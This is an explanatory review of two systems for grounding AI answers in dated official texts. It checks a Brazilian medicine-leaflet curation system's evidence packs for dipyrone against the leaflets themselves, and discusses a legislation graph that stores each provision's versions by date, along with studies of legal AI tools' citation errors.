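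| Dispensing | Dispensing pharmacist | Packs, equivalents, safe substitution | 17 products in packs of 30 tablets, with makers and barcodes |
| Administration | Nurse, or pharmacist preparing the medicine | Dose, dilution, stability, how to give it | 17 international identifiers, 24 names in several languages, related formulations |

The dispensing view comes closest to serving its purpose. The prescription view in the example contains no indication or restriction, and a nurse who opens the administration view gets two dozen synonyms but no dose. EP-001, which the example followed from the stored file to the curator's approval, doesn't appear in any of the four descriptions, probably because PRISMA's screens and data are not fully connected yet. The example therefore shows one path from a document to a pack and another from a database to a view, but doesn't connect them.

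In the example, the stored leaflet and the regulatory view give different registration numbers. The leaflet has 186200018, which Opella Healthcare also prints. The view has 183260351, and the product record behind it names the manufacturer as Sanofi Medley. Opella's list of amendments includes a transfer of the registration after a company split, which took effect in November 2023, so the view probably uses a record from before the transfer. PATOS has the right leaflet, but the pharmacist responsible for checking the registration would see an outdated entry.

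The prescription view gives a "defined daily dose" of 0.167 without a unit, which readers could easily misunderstand. One 500 mg tablet is 0.167 of 3 g, so the number is probably the share of a standard daily dose in one tablet. A doctor who read it as grams would conclude that the daily dose is a third of a tablet.

Neves and colleagues also describe how their system could support NoHarm, software that checks hospital prescriptions for problems such as drug interactions and wrong doses. About 200 Brazilian hospitals use it, according to the business news site NeoFeed. In their scenario, a doctor orders dipyrone for a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner. NoHarm would raise an alert, and PRISMA would add a pack, drawn from the professional leaflet, that classifies the interaction as moderate and recommends monitoring the patient's blood clotting. The doctor would also see how the interaction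 works, and the nurse would see what to monitor.

They have not tested this with NoHarm, but they say the scenario uses only real data from their system. Neither the 2025 patient leaflet nor the older professional leaflet mentions warfarin. The 2025 text does advise caution with drugs that the liver enzyme CYP3A4 breaks down, and a pharmacist could argue that this partly covers warfarin. That would be an inference from pharmacology, and the pack should label it as one. As with the pain limit, the newest professional leaflet may contain the missing statement. If it doesn't, the proposed alert would present somebody else's conclusion as if it had the regulator's authority.

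### How much of a view can rest on curated packs?

The system has 38 curated packs for five medicines: dipyrone, ceftriaxone, clonazepam, warfarin and adalimumab. That averages between seven and eight per medicine, or roughly one for each type of statement. A summary of the dipyrone example lists all 38, which could wrongly suggest that they are all about dipyrone.

PRISMA's ontology, a structured catalogue of substances and products, is far larger, with 300,134 records arranged from the general to the specific. For example, dipyrone leads to the 500 mg tablet, then to the pack of 30, the Novalgina brand, and the particular box with its barcode. PRISMA generated 55,555 context graphs from this catalogue in less than 0.45 seconds. No curator could have read them at that speed, so PRISMA must generate them by automatically combining existing records.

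The packs connect to the ontology through 119 links, so they directly support at most 0.04% of its records. They could be useful for more products than this suggests, because PRISMA could reuse a pack about dipyrone for every product that contains it. The 500 mg tablet alone comes in 92 trade presentations from 24 manufacturers. However, only five medicines have curated packs that PRISMA could reuse in this way.

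Neves and colleagues write that the packs sustain the ontology from which all the views derive. There are only 38 packs, so this can only describe a future system. At present, curated packs could support only a handful of statements about how to use five medicines, and everything else in the views has to come from imported data.

That isn't necessarily a problem. A barcode doesn't need the same kind of reading as a contraindication, and a reliable register with a date may be a good enough source for it. But Neves and colleagues call it an "architectural violation" to show users a statement that has skipped curation. They could limit this rule to statements about using medicines, or mark each item in a view as curated or imported. With the second option, the pharmacist looking at the outdated registration number would at least know that nobody had checked it against the leaflet.

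### What 37 acceptances and one rejection show

Curators accepted 37 of the 38 packs and rejected one. This record could come from very good drafts or from careless curators. If only one draft was wrong and the curators caught it, there would be 37 acceptances and one rejection. The result would be the same if ten drafts were wrong and the curators caught only one, but their success rate would be 10% instead of 100%. That rate can't be calculated from the decisions alone, because it depends on how many drafts were wrong.

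The number of corrections would be more informative than the number of acceptances, because a draft that a curator half rewrites and then accepts is counted only as accepted. Neves and colleagues let curators ask for a revision, but their formal specification has only four states (draft, under review, accepted and rejected) and doesn't let a pack return to an earlier one. It isn't clear which state a pack is in while somebody revises it, and they don't report the number of revisions. They also don't explain why the curator rejected the one pack, although the design requires a reason.

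The designers could test curators by adding deliberate errors to some drafts and counting how many the curators find. They could also ask a second pharmacist to answer the same questions from the leaflet without seeing the drafts, then compare the answers. Both tests would need more packs than the system has now. With an underlying error rate of 8%, experts who rechecked all 37 accepted packs would still find nothing wrong about one time in twenty. A recheck could start with the limit on pain and the section title in EP-001, one of the accepted packs.

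### The cost of curation

Neves and colleagues acknowledge that human curation takes time and money and may limit how quickly the system grows. They suggest starting with the most important medicines and then moving on to related ones. They don't report how long a pack takes, so only a rough calculation is possible.

If a pharmacist needs 15 minutes per pack, eight packs for each of 1,000 medicines would take 2,000 hours, or a little more than one person's working year. That seems manageable, but eight packs cover very little of a leaflet. The 2025 Novalgina leaflet has nine bullet points in its contraindications section alone. If each medicine needed 100 packs, the work would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 working years. Better language models could improve the drafts and reduce the time per pack, but a curator will still need some minutes to compare each draft with the source.

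Leaflets also change. The list of amendments for Novalgina's plain tablets has six entries from 2022 to 2024. If curators had to review every pack again for each new version, maintenance could soon take more effort than the original work. But most of these changes were narrow. One added a pack size, another concerned storage, and another updated just the legal details. Only the July 2022 amendment changed the sections on contraindications, warnings and side effects.

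PATOS keeps both versions, so software could compare them and send a curator only the packs whose sections had changed. This would need care, because a new warning in one section can affect the meaning of another. The system would also need a way to mark a pack as out of date. Under the current specification, an accepted pack never changes, and its checksum still matches the old version it cites. The pack would therefore remain "accepted" after ANVISA replaced the leaflet, unless the system checked whether the cited version was still current.

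Curation can also be too slow for some uses. Neves and colleagues accept that in an emergency, an immediate alert takes priority over a fully documented reading.

### Other designs

DrugRAG, one of several other systems that address parts of the same problem, retrieves drug information for language models and raised their accuracy on a pharmacist licensing exam by 7 to 21 percentage points. Neves and colleagues object that it relies on a technical search instead of a reading that somebody has approved. They describe the difference fairly, but their own system, unlike DrugRAG, does not yet have a measured benefit.

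They also mention medicX-KG, a knowledge graph of medicines, their uses and their interactions. They argue that such graphs usually lose the connection between a fact and its source document. The fault is common, but designers can avoid it by attaching a source to each fact with a standard such as W3C's PROV.

A closer parallel is Gravitate Health, a European project that publishes a guide to electronic medicine leaflets. Its examples include "preprocessed" and "processed" versions of leaflets, such as those for the HIV medicine Biktarvy. This resembles PATOS's separation of raw files from later stages. The guide uses FHIR, an international standard for exchanging health data. Neves and colleagues list full FHIR compatibility as future work.

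### The authors' criteria, admissions and commercial interest

Neves and colleagues propose five criteria for judging their system:

- **Provenance completeness:** every statement leads back to a specific document, version and section.
- **Interpretive traceability:** a reader can reconstruct how the model and the curator got from the source to the statement.
- **Curatorial coverage:** people have validated a known share of the clinically relevant statements.
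- **Contextual differentiation:** the same information takes a different form for each professional role and level of risk.
- **Institutional accountability:** the responsibilities of the machine, the professional and the institution are explicit.

They say the dipyrone example is preliminary evidence for all of these criteria except coverage, which it demonstrates only in part. The outdated registration number and the doubtful section title count against the first criterion. The fourth is hard to assess because the four views mostly show different information, not the same information in different forms.

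None of the criteria requires a statement to agree with its source. If the leaflet does not limit the medicine to mild or moderate pain, EP-001 would give a wrong answer but could still meet all five criteria by having an anchor, a record of how it came about, a curator's approval, a suitable view and a responsible institution.

The paper acknowledges much of this. It is presented as a position paper, claims no empirical validation, and states that the three layers have not been shown working together in production. The five medicines were chosen because they have plenty of documents, so the example provides little evidence about new medicines or ones with sparse evidence. The paper also warns of automation bias, since busy professionals may accept an Evidence Pack without checking it because it looks official. Tests with professionals are particularly important for the presentation layer.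 The paper cites a trial with 1,298 people in which language models working alone identified medical conditions 94.9% of the time, while people using the same models did so only 34.5% of the time, compared with 44.2% in the control group.

All the authors work with Pharmdata, the startup developing and funding the system. They disclose this, but they have an interest in presenting existing tools as inadequate. Pharmdata owns the PATOS repository, the curation records and the ontology, so outsiders can't inspect the other 37 packs. ANVISA's leaflets are public, so anyone can at least check the packs that appear in print against them.

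## A claim that a leaflet says nothing, checked against the leaflet

Besides EP-001, Neves and colleagues print a second Evidence Pack, EP-039, on the question "Is dipyrone safe for patients with G6PD deficiency?" Its type is normative silence because, they write, the professional leaflet for Novalgina does not address these patients. People with this inherited disorder have too little of an enzyme that protects red blood cells, so some medicines can make the cells break down (haemolysis). Four published leaflets for Novalgina and its sister brand Anador list the deficiency as a reason not to take dipyrone. The claim of silence is therefore probably wrong, although the exact leaflet it is based on is not among the four.

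### What silence means in a set of rules

Neves and colleagues take the idea of normative silence from the Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin. In *Normative Systems* (1971), Alchourrón and Bulygin take the properties relevant to a set of rules, combine them into every possible case, and ask which answer the rules give for each. A normative gap is a case for which the rules give no answer.

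An invented leaflet has two rules: adults may take the medicine, and children with kidney failure must not. There are four cases, since a patient may be an adult or a child, with or without kidney failure.

| Patient | Answer under the two rules |
|---|---|
| Adult with healthy kidneys | Permitted |
| Adult with kidney failure | Permitted |
| Child with kidney failure | Forbidden |
| Child with healthy kidneys | None |

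No rule forbids or explicitly allows the medicine for the child with healthy kidneys. One could call it permitted, but only in the weak sense that nothing prohibits it. Permission in the strong sense needs a rule that grants it, like the one a doctor can point to when treating the adult.

Some sets of rules include a general rule for cases they don't mention. Criminal courts can't punish conduct that no law made an offence, so silence in criminal law works as permission. A travel policy might instead exclude every expense it doesn't list. The Novalgina leaflets contain no such general rule, so Neves and colleagues are right that silence in a leaflet would mean neither permission nor safety.

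The dipyrone example fits the theory less well than the paper suggests, though. The leaflets approve dipyrone for pain and fever in general. If they really did omit G6PD deficiency, a patient with the disorder would arguably still fall under that general approval, like the adult with kidney failure in the table. Alchourrón and Bulygin use a separate term, "axiological gap", for cases where the rules give an answer but leave out a property that should have changed it. A doctor should therefore see more on the screen than "The leaflet does not mention this condition", which omits the general approval and the risk that somebody might wrongly rely on it.

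### What the leaflets contain

The older professional leaflet from Sanofi-Aventis contraindicates Novalgina in patients "with congenital glucose-6-phosphate dehydrogenase (G6PD) deficiency (risk of haemolysis)" (translated). The two patient leaflets that Opella Healthcare published in 2025 have the same contraindication and explain that haemolysis can lead to anaemia. So does Opella Healthcare's professional leaflet for Anador, which comes in the same strengths as the plain Novalgina tablets.

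| Leaflet | Written for | Date | Rules out use with G6PD deficiency? | Names warfarin as an interaction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novalgina, 1 g effervescent tablet | Professionals | Copy stored May 2024 | Yes | No |
| Novalgina, 1 g effervescent tablet | Patients | Approved January 2025 | Yes | No |
| Novalgina, 500 mg and 1 g plain tablets | Patients | Approved January 2025 | Yes | No |
| Anador, 500 mg and 1 g tablets | Professionals | Copy stored May 2026 | Yes | No |
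| Novalgina, plain tablets | Professionals | 16 January 2026 | Not checked | Not checked |

The last row is the document that EP-001 cites and that EP-039 presumably relies on. Six web searches found no copy. The comparison did not include ANVISA's own leaflet database, which is the obvious place to look next. A leaflet for another brand, tablet or kind of reader can't prove what this one contains.

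The other leaflets make an omission unlikely. According to Opella's list of amendments, the contraindications section of the professional Novalgina leaflet changed in July 2022 and not again up to the January 2025 version. For EP-039 to be right, the company would have had to drop the warning from the professional text either in July 2022, while leaving it in the patient version, or during 2025. Either way, it would have kept the warning for Anador. Sanofi Medley's patient leaflet for generic dipyrone tablets, *dipirona monoidratada*, also lists the deficiency.

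Neves and colleagues could settle this in a few minutes, since PATOS holds the January 2026 file. If the contraindication is there, the leaflet forbids the use rather than leaving a gap, and a doctor who trusted EP-039 would treat a prohibition as an open question.

### How the mistake could have happened

EP-039 may never have been curated. The system has 38 curated packs, so number 39 falls outside them if the numbers run in order, and Neves and colleagues show a curator's decision for EP-001 but none for EP-039. They may have written it by hand to illustrate the category. If so, it is weak evidence about how well Lector or its curators work, but the paper's main example of silence would still be a claim that nobody had compared with the text.

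A mix-up of files is another possible explanation, since Lector's section titles match those of the patient leaflet. But both 2025 patient leaflets also list G6PD deficiency, so opening the wrong one would not by itself lead to the false claim that the leaflet doesn't mention it.

Lector could also have retrieved the wrong section. A question about a group of patients would likely lead to "special populations", which in the older professional leaflet covers elderly people and children. For other groups at risk, it refers the reader to the contraindications and warnings. A program that retrieved this section without following the reference would find no mention of G6PD deficiency.

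Even if the model summarised the right section, it may have dropped the line about the deficiency. That line is the eighth of nine bullet points in the 2025 patient leaflets and the fifth of six in the older professional leaflet. A short summary might keep only allergy, bone marrow disease and pregnancy.

Language could also explain the claim. The leaflets are in Portuguese, where the enzyme is "glicose-6-fosfato-desidrogenase", so a search for the English "glucose-6-phosphate" finds nothing, although a search for "G6PD" finds the line in all four leaflets. Or the January 2026 text may have changed. The published example doesn't contain enough information to choose between these explanations.

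### The warfarin alert has the opposite problem

Neves and colleagues tie the pack behind their proposed alert about the blood thinner warfarin to the fifth version of the professional leaflet. All four leaflets in the table have full sections on interactions, but none mentions warfarin or anticoagulants as a class. The sections list ciclosporin, methotrexate, low-dose aspirin and bupropion, and those in the newer leaflets also list valproate, efavirenz, methadone, tacrolimus and sertraline.

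As of January 2025, the interactions section of the professional text for the plain tablets had last changed in March 2021, so a statement about warfarin would probably have had to be added during 2025. If it wasn't, EP-039 contains a claim that the leaflet has no rule on a point where it does have one, and the warfarin pack includes a rule that isn't in the leaflet.

The claim "The leaflet does not mention warfarin" is easy to get wrong, because the Portuguese word is "varfarina" and a leaflet may name the whole class of drugs instead. Opella's *NOVALGINA FLASH*, the leaflet for a product that combines dipyrone with caffeine, advises caution in patients who take anticoagulants. A search for "warfarin" alone would miss this advice, so the check needs more than one search term. The advice still doesn't support the proposed alert, because it belongs to a different medicine and may relate to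 the caffeine.

### Why an absence is hard to anchor

Anyone can check the claim that Novalgina is contraindicated in G6PD deficiency by reading one line. A claim that a leaflet doesn't mention G6PD deficiency can only be anchored to the whole document, so the reader has to go through all of it to confirm the claim. The older professional leaflet has eleven pages. A single line about the deficiency is enough to refute the claim, but the reader may have to search most of the leaflet to find it.

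A statement that information is missing is easier to handle. The four leaflets state that no data are available on interactions between dipyrone and food. A pack can cite that sentence like any other, and should not give it the type "normative silence", because the leaflets do address the question.

Neves and colleagues already have a category for a failed search. Among the limits that a pack must declare, they separate documentary gaps, where information is "not available or not located", from normative silence, where the source makes no explicit statement. A system that has only run a search should record "not located". It needs more evidence before it can move the question to the stronger category:

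| What to record | For the G6PD question |
|---|---|
| Documents searched | The professional leaflet of 16 January 2026, with its checksum |
| Completeness of the text | Confirmation that the software converted every page, including tables and images |
| Terms used | "G6PD", "glicose-6-fosfato", "favismo" (another name for the disorder), "hemólise", "anemia hemolítica" |
| Broader wording considered | "Diseases of the haematopoietic system", which the leaflets also list as a contraindication |
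| References followed | From special populations to contraindications and warnings |
| Full reading | Who read the entire leaflet, and when |

Searching for keywords can't replace reading the full leaflet, because its broader wording may cover a case without naming it. Suppose the line on G6PD deficiency were missing. The leaflet would still rule out dipyrone for people with diseases of the haematopoietic system, which produces blood cells. A pharmacist would have to decide whether these include G6PD deficiency, an enzyme defect in red blood cells. A keyword search for the deficiency would find nothing, although the leaflet might well cover it.

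The list of documents matters because Brazilian law has more than one kind of leaflet. RDC 47/2009, the regulation on leaflets, defines a leaflet as a legal health document and the patient leaflet as a separate type that ANVISA approves. Information missing from the patient leaflet may still appear in the one for professionals, so the claim "the leaflet does not mention it" is incomplete unless it identifies which leaflet.

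### How a good search produces false silences

Recall is the share of relevant passages that a search finds. Suppose a hospital asks a system 1,000 questions about its medicines. The leaflets contain answers to 900 of them and nothing on the other 100. The search has a recall of 95%, and the system never invents a passage.

The system finds the answer to 855 questions, wrongly reports "not stated" for 45, and correctly reports "not stated" for the other 100. It handles 95.5% of the questions correctly, but 45 of its 145 "not stated" reports are false, so a doctor who reads one has a 31% chance of being misled.

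In general, if the documents answer a share *p* of the questions and the search has recall *r*, the false share of all reported silences is

*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)].

| Questions the leaflets answer | Recall 90% | Recall 95% | Recall 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 47% | 31% | 8% |
| 990 of 1,000 | 91% | 83% | 50% |

A report that a document says nothing about a question becomes less reliable as the documents cover the subject more completely. This is a problem for medicine leaflets, whose drafters try to anticipate the conditions that doctors ask about. If the leaflets answered 990 of 1,000 questions, even a search with 99% recall would miss about 10 answers, and about half of its reports of silence would be wrong.

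A second, different search helps if it misses different passages from the first. If it also had 95% recall, it would find about 43 of the 45 missed answers, and only about 2% of the remaining silences would be false. But real searches tend to miss the same passages. If the file-conversion software had lost 20 of the 45 passages, no search of the converted text could find them, and about 17% of the reported silences would still be false. Searching more leaflets has a similar weakness, because the dipyrone leaflets share much of their wording, and a term that fails in one will usually fail in the others.

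A system doesn't need search for a single leaflet. Eleven pages fit easily into the input of a current language model, so the model can work from the whole text instead of a few retrieved passages. It may still overlook the eighth bullet point, but the passage will be in its input. A person can also read the leaflet once with a list of all the questions marked "not located", which takes far less time than a full reading for each question.

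Neves and colleagues argue that language models tend to confuse a missing prohibition with an explicit permission, but they don't measure how often this happens, and they report no recall figure for Lector. The closest figure they cite comes from a review of 89 studies of language models in patient care, which recorded incomplete output in 76.4% of the studies. This figure doesn't measure the share of answers that were incomplete, and an incomplete answer is not always a false report of silence. The designers could easily test Lector directly by giving it questions that a leaflet is known to answer and counting how often it drafts a pack of the silence type.

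### A silence can end with the next version

The older professional leaflet states that no data are available on whether dipyrone interferes with laboratory tests. The 2025 patient leaflets and the Anador leaflet report interference with certain tests for creatinine, triglycerides, HDL cholesterol and uric acid. A pack based on the older statement would now be out of date, but software could easily flag the pack because the sentence it cites has changed.

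A pack that correctly records that a leaflet says nothing about a topic cites no sentence. If curators review only the packs whose cited sections have changed, they will never see this one again, even when a new version of the leaflet adds the missing warning. The new text could appear anywhere in the leaflet, so the system has to rerun every search term on each new version, and a person has to read every passage that was added or reworded.

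## Brazilian legislation stored by date

ANVISA approves each medicine leaflet as a complete document, but legislatures usually change statutes piece by piece, sometimes replacing one sentence among thousands. Anyone who needs the law as it stood on a given day has to work out which sentences had changed by then. Researchers have found in several countries that AI assistants for legal research often cite real laws but still give wrong answers, sometimes because the text is out of date. In response, Hudson de Martim, of Brazil's Federal Senate, has designed a database that stores every provision with its dates, so that software can look up the wording in force at the time.

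### Real sources, wrong answers

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) is a preregistered test of three research tools from the legal publishers LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Each tool made a false statement, or cited a source that did not support its statement, on 17% to 33% of queries. According to the study's 2024 preprint, Lexis+ AI answered 65% of queries accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%, so a tool's error rate alone can make it seem more useful than it is.

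Those products date from 2024, but newer models don't automatically cite better. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of false citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1, now an old model, did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

Lawyers also make mistakes, so an error rate of 20% doesn't prove that a person would have done better. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared four AI products with lawyers on 200 questions about US law in *VLAIR* (2025). According to LawSites in *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), the products scored within four points of one another and were more accurate than the lawyers.

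In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight experimental systems on the EU's data protection regulation and a national civil code, using 317 expert-checked questions. They split every answer into individual claims and compared each claim with the evidence. The share of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim ranged from 8% to 48%. The best system combined keyword search with GPT-5. Fewer than 2% of its claims were faulty, but its answers on the regulation averaged 18 claims, and one in five of those answers contained a faulty claim.

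Das and colleagues also report how many answers contained a contradicted claim, the more serious error. In 5 of the 16 results, this number is higher than the number of answers with any faulty claim, which is impossible under their definitions. The two measures may come from different checks, so it would be unwise to rely on the split between unsupported and contradicted claims.

Only 3 of the 317 questions depended on a date or a jurisdiction, so this study can't show how often the systems used outdated law.

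### When the cited law is out of date

In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) directly tested the handling of dates with 312 questions about German statutes. A language model drafted 697 questions, and legal experts rejected more than half. In one question, a tenant in February 2025 objects by email to an eviction. The objection is valid because the requirement for a handwritten signature ended on 1 January. Other questions concern events before an amendment, so applying the current text gives the wrong answer.

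Prior and colleagues tested the models with no help, with web search, and with a search restricted to provisions valid on the date in the question. The table shows the share of answers with the right outcome, followed by the share that applied the right version throughout.

| Model and type of question | No help | Web search | Search restricted by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, law amended after its training | 40% / 14% | 47% / 17% | 83% / 75% |
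| ChatGPT-5.2, law since amended | 50% / 35% | 47% / 45% | 73% / 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, law since amended | 35% / 15% | 64% / 63% | 79% / 73% |

Many of the questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model can reach the right outcome by luck. ChatGPT-5.1 got 40% of outcomes right without help, but none of those answers had fully correct reasoning. The models were told to rely only on the legal texts provided, even when there were none, which may have lowered some scores. Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer 25 of 113 questions when given no texts. A language model graded the answers, though a legal expert who scored 192 of them mostly agreed with it.

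Web search worked noticeably worse for events before late 2014 than for later ones, as one would expect if search engines favour the current text of a law.

The results are much better when the question is simpler. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) tested eleven models on 209 rates, thresholds and other figures from past versions of the French tax code. The models got 3.0% right from memory, 2.7% when they could read the current code, and 98.3% when a search selected the version in force on the stated date.

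The two low scores are partly due to the test's design, because Cymbler and colleagues had removed any question that a model could answer from memory, and almost every answer they kept was missing from the current code. The 98.3% result is more informative, but 175 of the 209 questions named the article to look in. The German questions describe a situation, and the assistant has to find the relevant provisions itself, which probably explains much of the difference.

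In the French system, text search finds the article, then a date lookup picks the version. De Martim separates the two steps in the same way but stores much more about how the versions relate.

### One provision, many versions

*Graph RAG for Legal Norms* (De Martim, 2025) describes storing legislation as a graph, a set of records joined by labelled links. The method borrows from library cataloguing, which separates a work from its particular texts. *Hamlet*, for example, is one work with differing editions.

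| Record | What it represents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | The lasting identity of a law | Brazil's 1988 Constitution |
| Component | The lasting identity of one part | The opening sentence of Article 6 |
| Temporal Version | The state of that part from a certain date | The version dated 14 February 2000 |
| Language Version | The wording in one language | The Portuguese text |
| Action | A command in one law that changes another | Article 1 of Constitutional Amendment 26 |

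The wording belongs to the Language Version, so "Article 6" keeps its identity however often its text changes. The Action ends the old version and produces the new one, much like an activity in PROV. A reader can follow the Action's links from a sentence to the act that changed it, or from an act to everything it changed.

Laws also have parts within parts, so a change to one article produces a new version of the chapter that contains it, the title above the chapter, and the whole law. De Martim builds each new parent version from the latest versions of its children, whatever their dates, which avoids the waste of copying all the text each time.

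An amendment of 14 September 1993 changed Chapter IV of Title II of the Constitution. The new version of Title II points to the 1993 version of Chapter IV and to the existing 1988 versions of the other chapters. The database stores those 1988 versions only once, although they now belong to both versions of the title. Anyone who compares the two versions of the title can immediately see that only Chapter IV differs.

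Amending a provision sometimes also requires new versions of the provisions below it. A list item may make no sense without the opening words of its article, so de Martim adds those words to the item's searchable text. If an amendment changes the opening words, every item beneath them needs a new version too. The graph therefore saves less space for articles with long lists than the example of Title II suggests.

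### Article 6 on three dates

Article 6 of the Brazilian Constitution lists social rights such as education, health and work. Amendment 26 added housing in 2000, and Amendment 64 added food in 2010. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (De Martim, 2026) uses this history as a test case. A user might ask for the article's opening sentence as it stood on three dates.

| Date in the question | Version in force | Housing? | Food? | Act that produced it |
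|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2000 | The original, from 5 October 1988 | No | No | The Constitution as enacted |
| 20 May 2001 | From 15 February 2000 | Yes | No | Amendment 26 |
| 1 December 2010 | From 2010 | Yes | Yes | Amendment 64 |

For 20 May 2001, the retrieval works like this:

1. The system matches the user's words to the component "opening sentence of Article 6". This step can go wrong, so it returns a ranked list of candidates.
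2. It selects the version of that component whose period of validity includes 20 May 2001.
3. It fetches the Portuguese wording of that version.
4. If the user wants to know why the text mentions housing, it follows the link to the Action and from there to Amendment 26.
5. A language model writes the answer.

The same steps give the other two rows, with only the date changed in step 2.

A search by text similarity has no equivalent of step 2. The versions of Article 6 share nearly all their words, so they are as hard to tell apart as the 30-day and 60-day travel clauses. For the question "Did the right to housing exist in 1999?", the search would tend to favour the later versions that mention housing, as happened with the PyTorch setting.

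The graph may also be wrong about when a change took effect. Amendment 26 is dated 14 February 2000, as is the identifier of the version it produced, but the amendment took effect on publication, one day later. A program that searched by the date in the identifier would add housing to the Constitution a day early. One day will seldom matter, but some laws take effect months or years after their official date. The database therefore needs a separate field for the start of validity, and somebody has to fill it in correctly.

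### An AI agent with a fixed set of queries

Even when a database is well organised, an AI agent that writes its own queries may leave out the date filter. The query will still run and may return a repealed provision that looks plausible. In *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025), de Martim therefore proposes an interface that offers the agent a fixed set of operations. The agent chooses the operations and supplies the details, but it can't write its own queries.

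| Operation | What it returns |
|---|---|
| resolveItemReference | Provisions that may match the user's words, each with a confidence score |
| getValidVersions | The version or versions valid on a date |
| getApplicableVersions | The version or versions that applied on a date |
| getVersionTextUnits | The wording of a version |
| getActionsBySource | The changes that a particular act made |

The last operation can find, for example, every provision that Amendment 26 changed. Text search does this poorly because the current text of those provisions may not mention the amendment. The graph contains the links, so the agent only has to request them.

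De Martim calls systems of this kind "deterministic legal agents", which promises more than the design provides. Once the agent has fixed the provision and the date, and as long as nobody changes the graph, the same operation always returns the same result. That covers steps 2 to 4 in the example. The rest of the process can still vary or go wrong, as de Martim acknowledges:

- **The question.** The model has to work out what the user wants and which date matters. For the train fare from Lyon, it would need the day the employee came home, not the day they asked.
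- **The match.** "Article 6" could refer to many laws, and the agent may pick the wrong one.
- **The encoding.** If somebody enters the wrong start date for an amendment, the system will return the same wrong answer every time.
- **The wording.** The model may still drop a condition or overstate the result when it writes the answer.

The interface can reject a malformed request, such as one with an impossible date. It can't detect when a valid request is inadequate for the question, for example because the agent never looked for a relevant exception. But every operation is logged, so a reviewer can see which provision and version the agent retrieved. An ordinary similarity search shows a reviewer which passages came back, but often not why one version outranked another.

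Encoding may take the most work of these problems to solve. An amending act often gives only the new words and where they go, so somebody has to apply each change to the existing text. Language models cannot yet do this reliably. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a test in which models produced exactly the right text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. Some of the failures may have been trivial punctuation differences, but in a chain, a mistake in one version can carry over into all the later ones. De Martim recommends human review when a model or a parser divides a law into its parts, and human review makes sense for amendments too.

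### The text, its legal effect and its origin

A dated version shows what the text was on a given day. In *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, de Martim distinguishes this from whether the text was in force and applied to the events in question, and from which act made it so.

A text can exist long before it takes effect, and the French tax corpus includes versions that do not do so until 2031. A text can also be in force without applying to a particular case. On 3 August 2026 the company's 60-day limit was in force, but under clause 12 it did not apply to a journey that ended in June. De Martim's interface stores separate periods for validity and applicability. If the period of applicability is missing, a system may use the period of validity instead. That would happen to give the right answer for 10 June under the travel policy, but it would fail for any law that applies to events before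 it came into force.

The applicability field is a stored interpretation, even though it sits beside the text in the database, because someone has to read clause 12 and enter its effect as a pair of dates. Some conditions, such as the sick-leave exception in clause 9, can't be expressed as a pair of dates.

A lawyer has to be able to justify relying on a text, so it matters which act produced its wording. Article 6 included housing in 2001, for example, but a court may also want to know that Amendment 26 added it.

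The database should also record when each fact was entered. Suppose that in January a clerk enters the wrong start date for an amendment, and a colleague corrects it in March. An official who relied on the database in February may need to show what it contained then. The interface accepts a second date for requesting the law as the database represented it at that time.

Storing legislation by date is not enough when courts change the meaning of a text without changing its words. The clause on the presumption of innocence in Brazil's Constitution has stayed the same since 1988, so even a perfect archive would return identical words for every date since then. Yet courts have changed their position on whether a person can be imprisoned after an appeal court confirms the conviction but before the final judgment. They allowed it in 1991, barred it in 2009, allowed it again in 2016 and barred it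 again in 2019. In 2024 the Supreme Court allowed immediate imprisonment after jury convictions.

De Martim suggests recording binding court rulings as events, as amendments are. But a ruling may bind only the parties or only some courts, and two courts may disagree. He treats these as open problems and says a system should flag an implied change for a person to interpret instead of deciding by itself.

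### What has been tested

De Martim's three papers describe the design of the graph and the interface and trace examples through it, but they contain no measurements of how well either works. The 2026 paper rates other approaches as weak, partial or strong on structure, time and provenance, but these ratings are his own judgement. It also cites two of his earlier papers as evidence that one system can combine all the features he wants. A public website shows the Constitution divided into components and versions, so the basic data structure does exist outside the papers.

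The French and German studies provide good evidence for selecting the version by date, which is one part of the design. When Prior and colleagues removed the date filter for some of their questions, accuracy fell substantially. But neither study used de Martim's graph, and Cymbler and colleagues point out that their method needs no graph. For someone who wants only the tax rate for 2018, a table of articles with start and end dates may be enough.

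The graph should be more useful for finding out which act changed a provision, what else that act changed, or how an entire chapter read on a given day. Nobody has measured how much better it does on these questions. The closest evidence comes from Stuhlmann and colleagues, whose system answered many more questions about changes in software documentation when it stored the differences between versions. *LexKairos* (2026) offers part of a suitable test, with separate tasks for finding when a version took effect, which version was in force at a given time, and whether a particular version was in force. A fuller test would also check which acts and links the system retrieved, since it can reach the right answer through the wrong ones.

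### Versions of provisions or copies of whole laws

PATOS keeps a complete file for each version of a leaflet. The same approach is possible for legislation, but it gets unwieldy when a long law changes often. The French tax code has had 3,696 different articles, and Cymbler and colleagues collected 21,040 versions of them. Article 81 alone has 94 versions, so an archive of whole copies would need at least 94 copies of the code. Even if each copy contained only half the articles, the archive would hold about 174,000 article texts, most of them duplicates.

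Duplicate articles cost little to store, but they can make search results worse. If an article stayed the same through thirty copies of the code, a similarity search could fill its top results with thirty identical passages and leave out a relevant exception. A system can avoid this by removing duplicates or by searching only the copy for the right date. It would still have to compare copies to find what changed and consult other records to find which act changed it.

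Whole files can be exact copies of what an authority published, which is an important advantage. A leaflet in PATOS is the text that ANVISA approved. The dated versions in de Martim's graph usually have a weaker status, because the updated texts that Brazilian compilers produce by applying amendments are unofficial. Germany has no public, legally authoritative database of past consolidated statutes that software can read, so Prior and colleagues used a privately run website.

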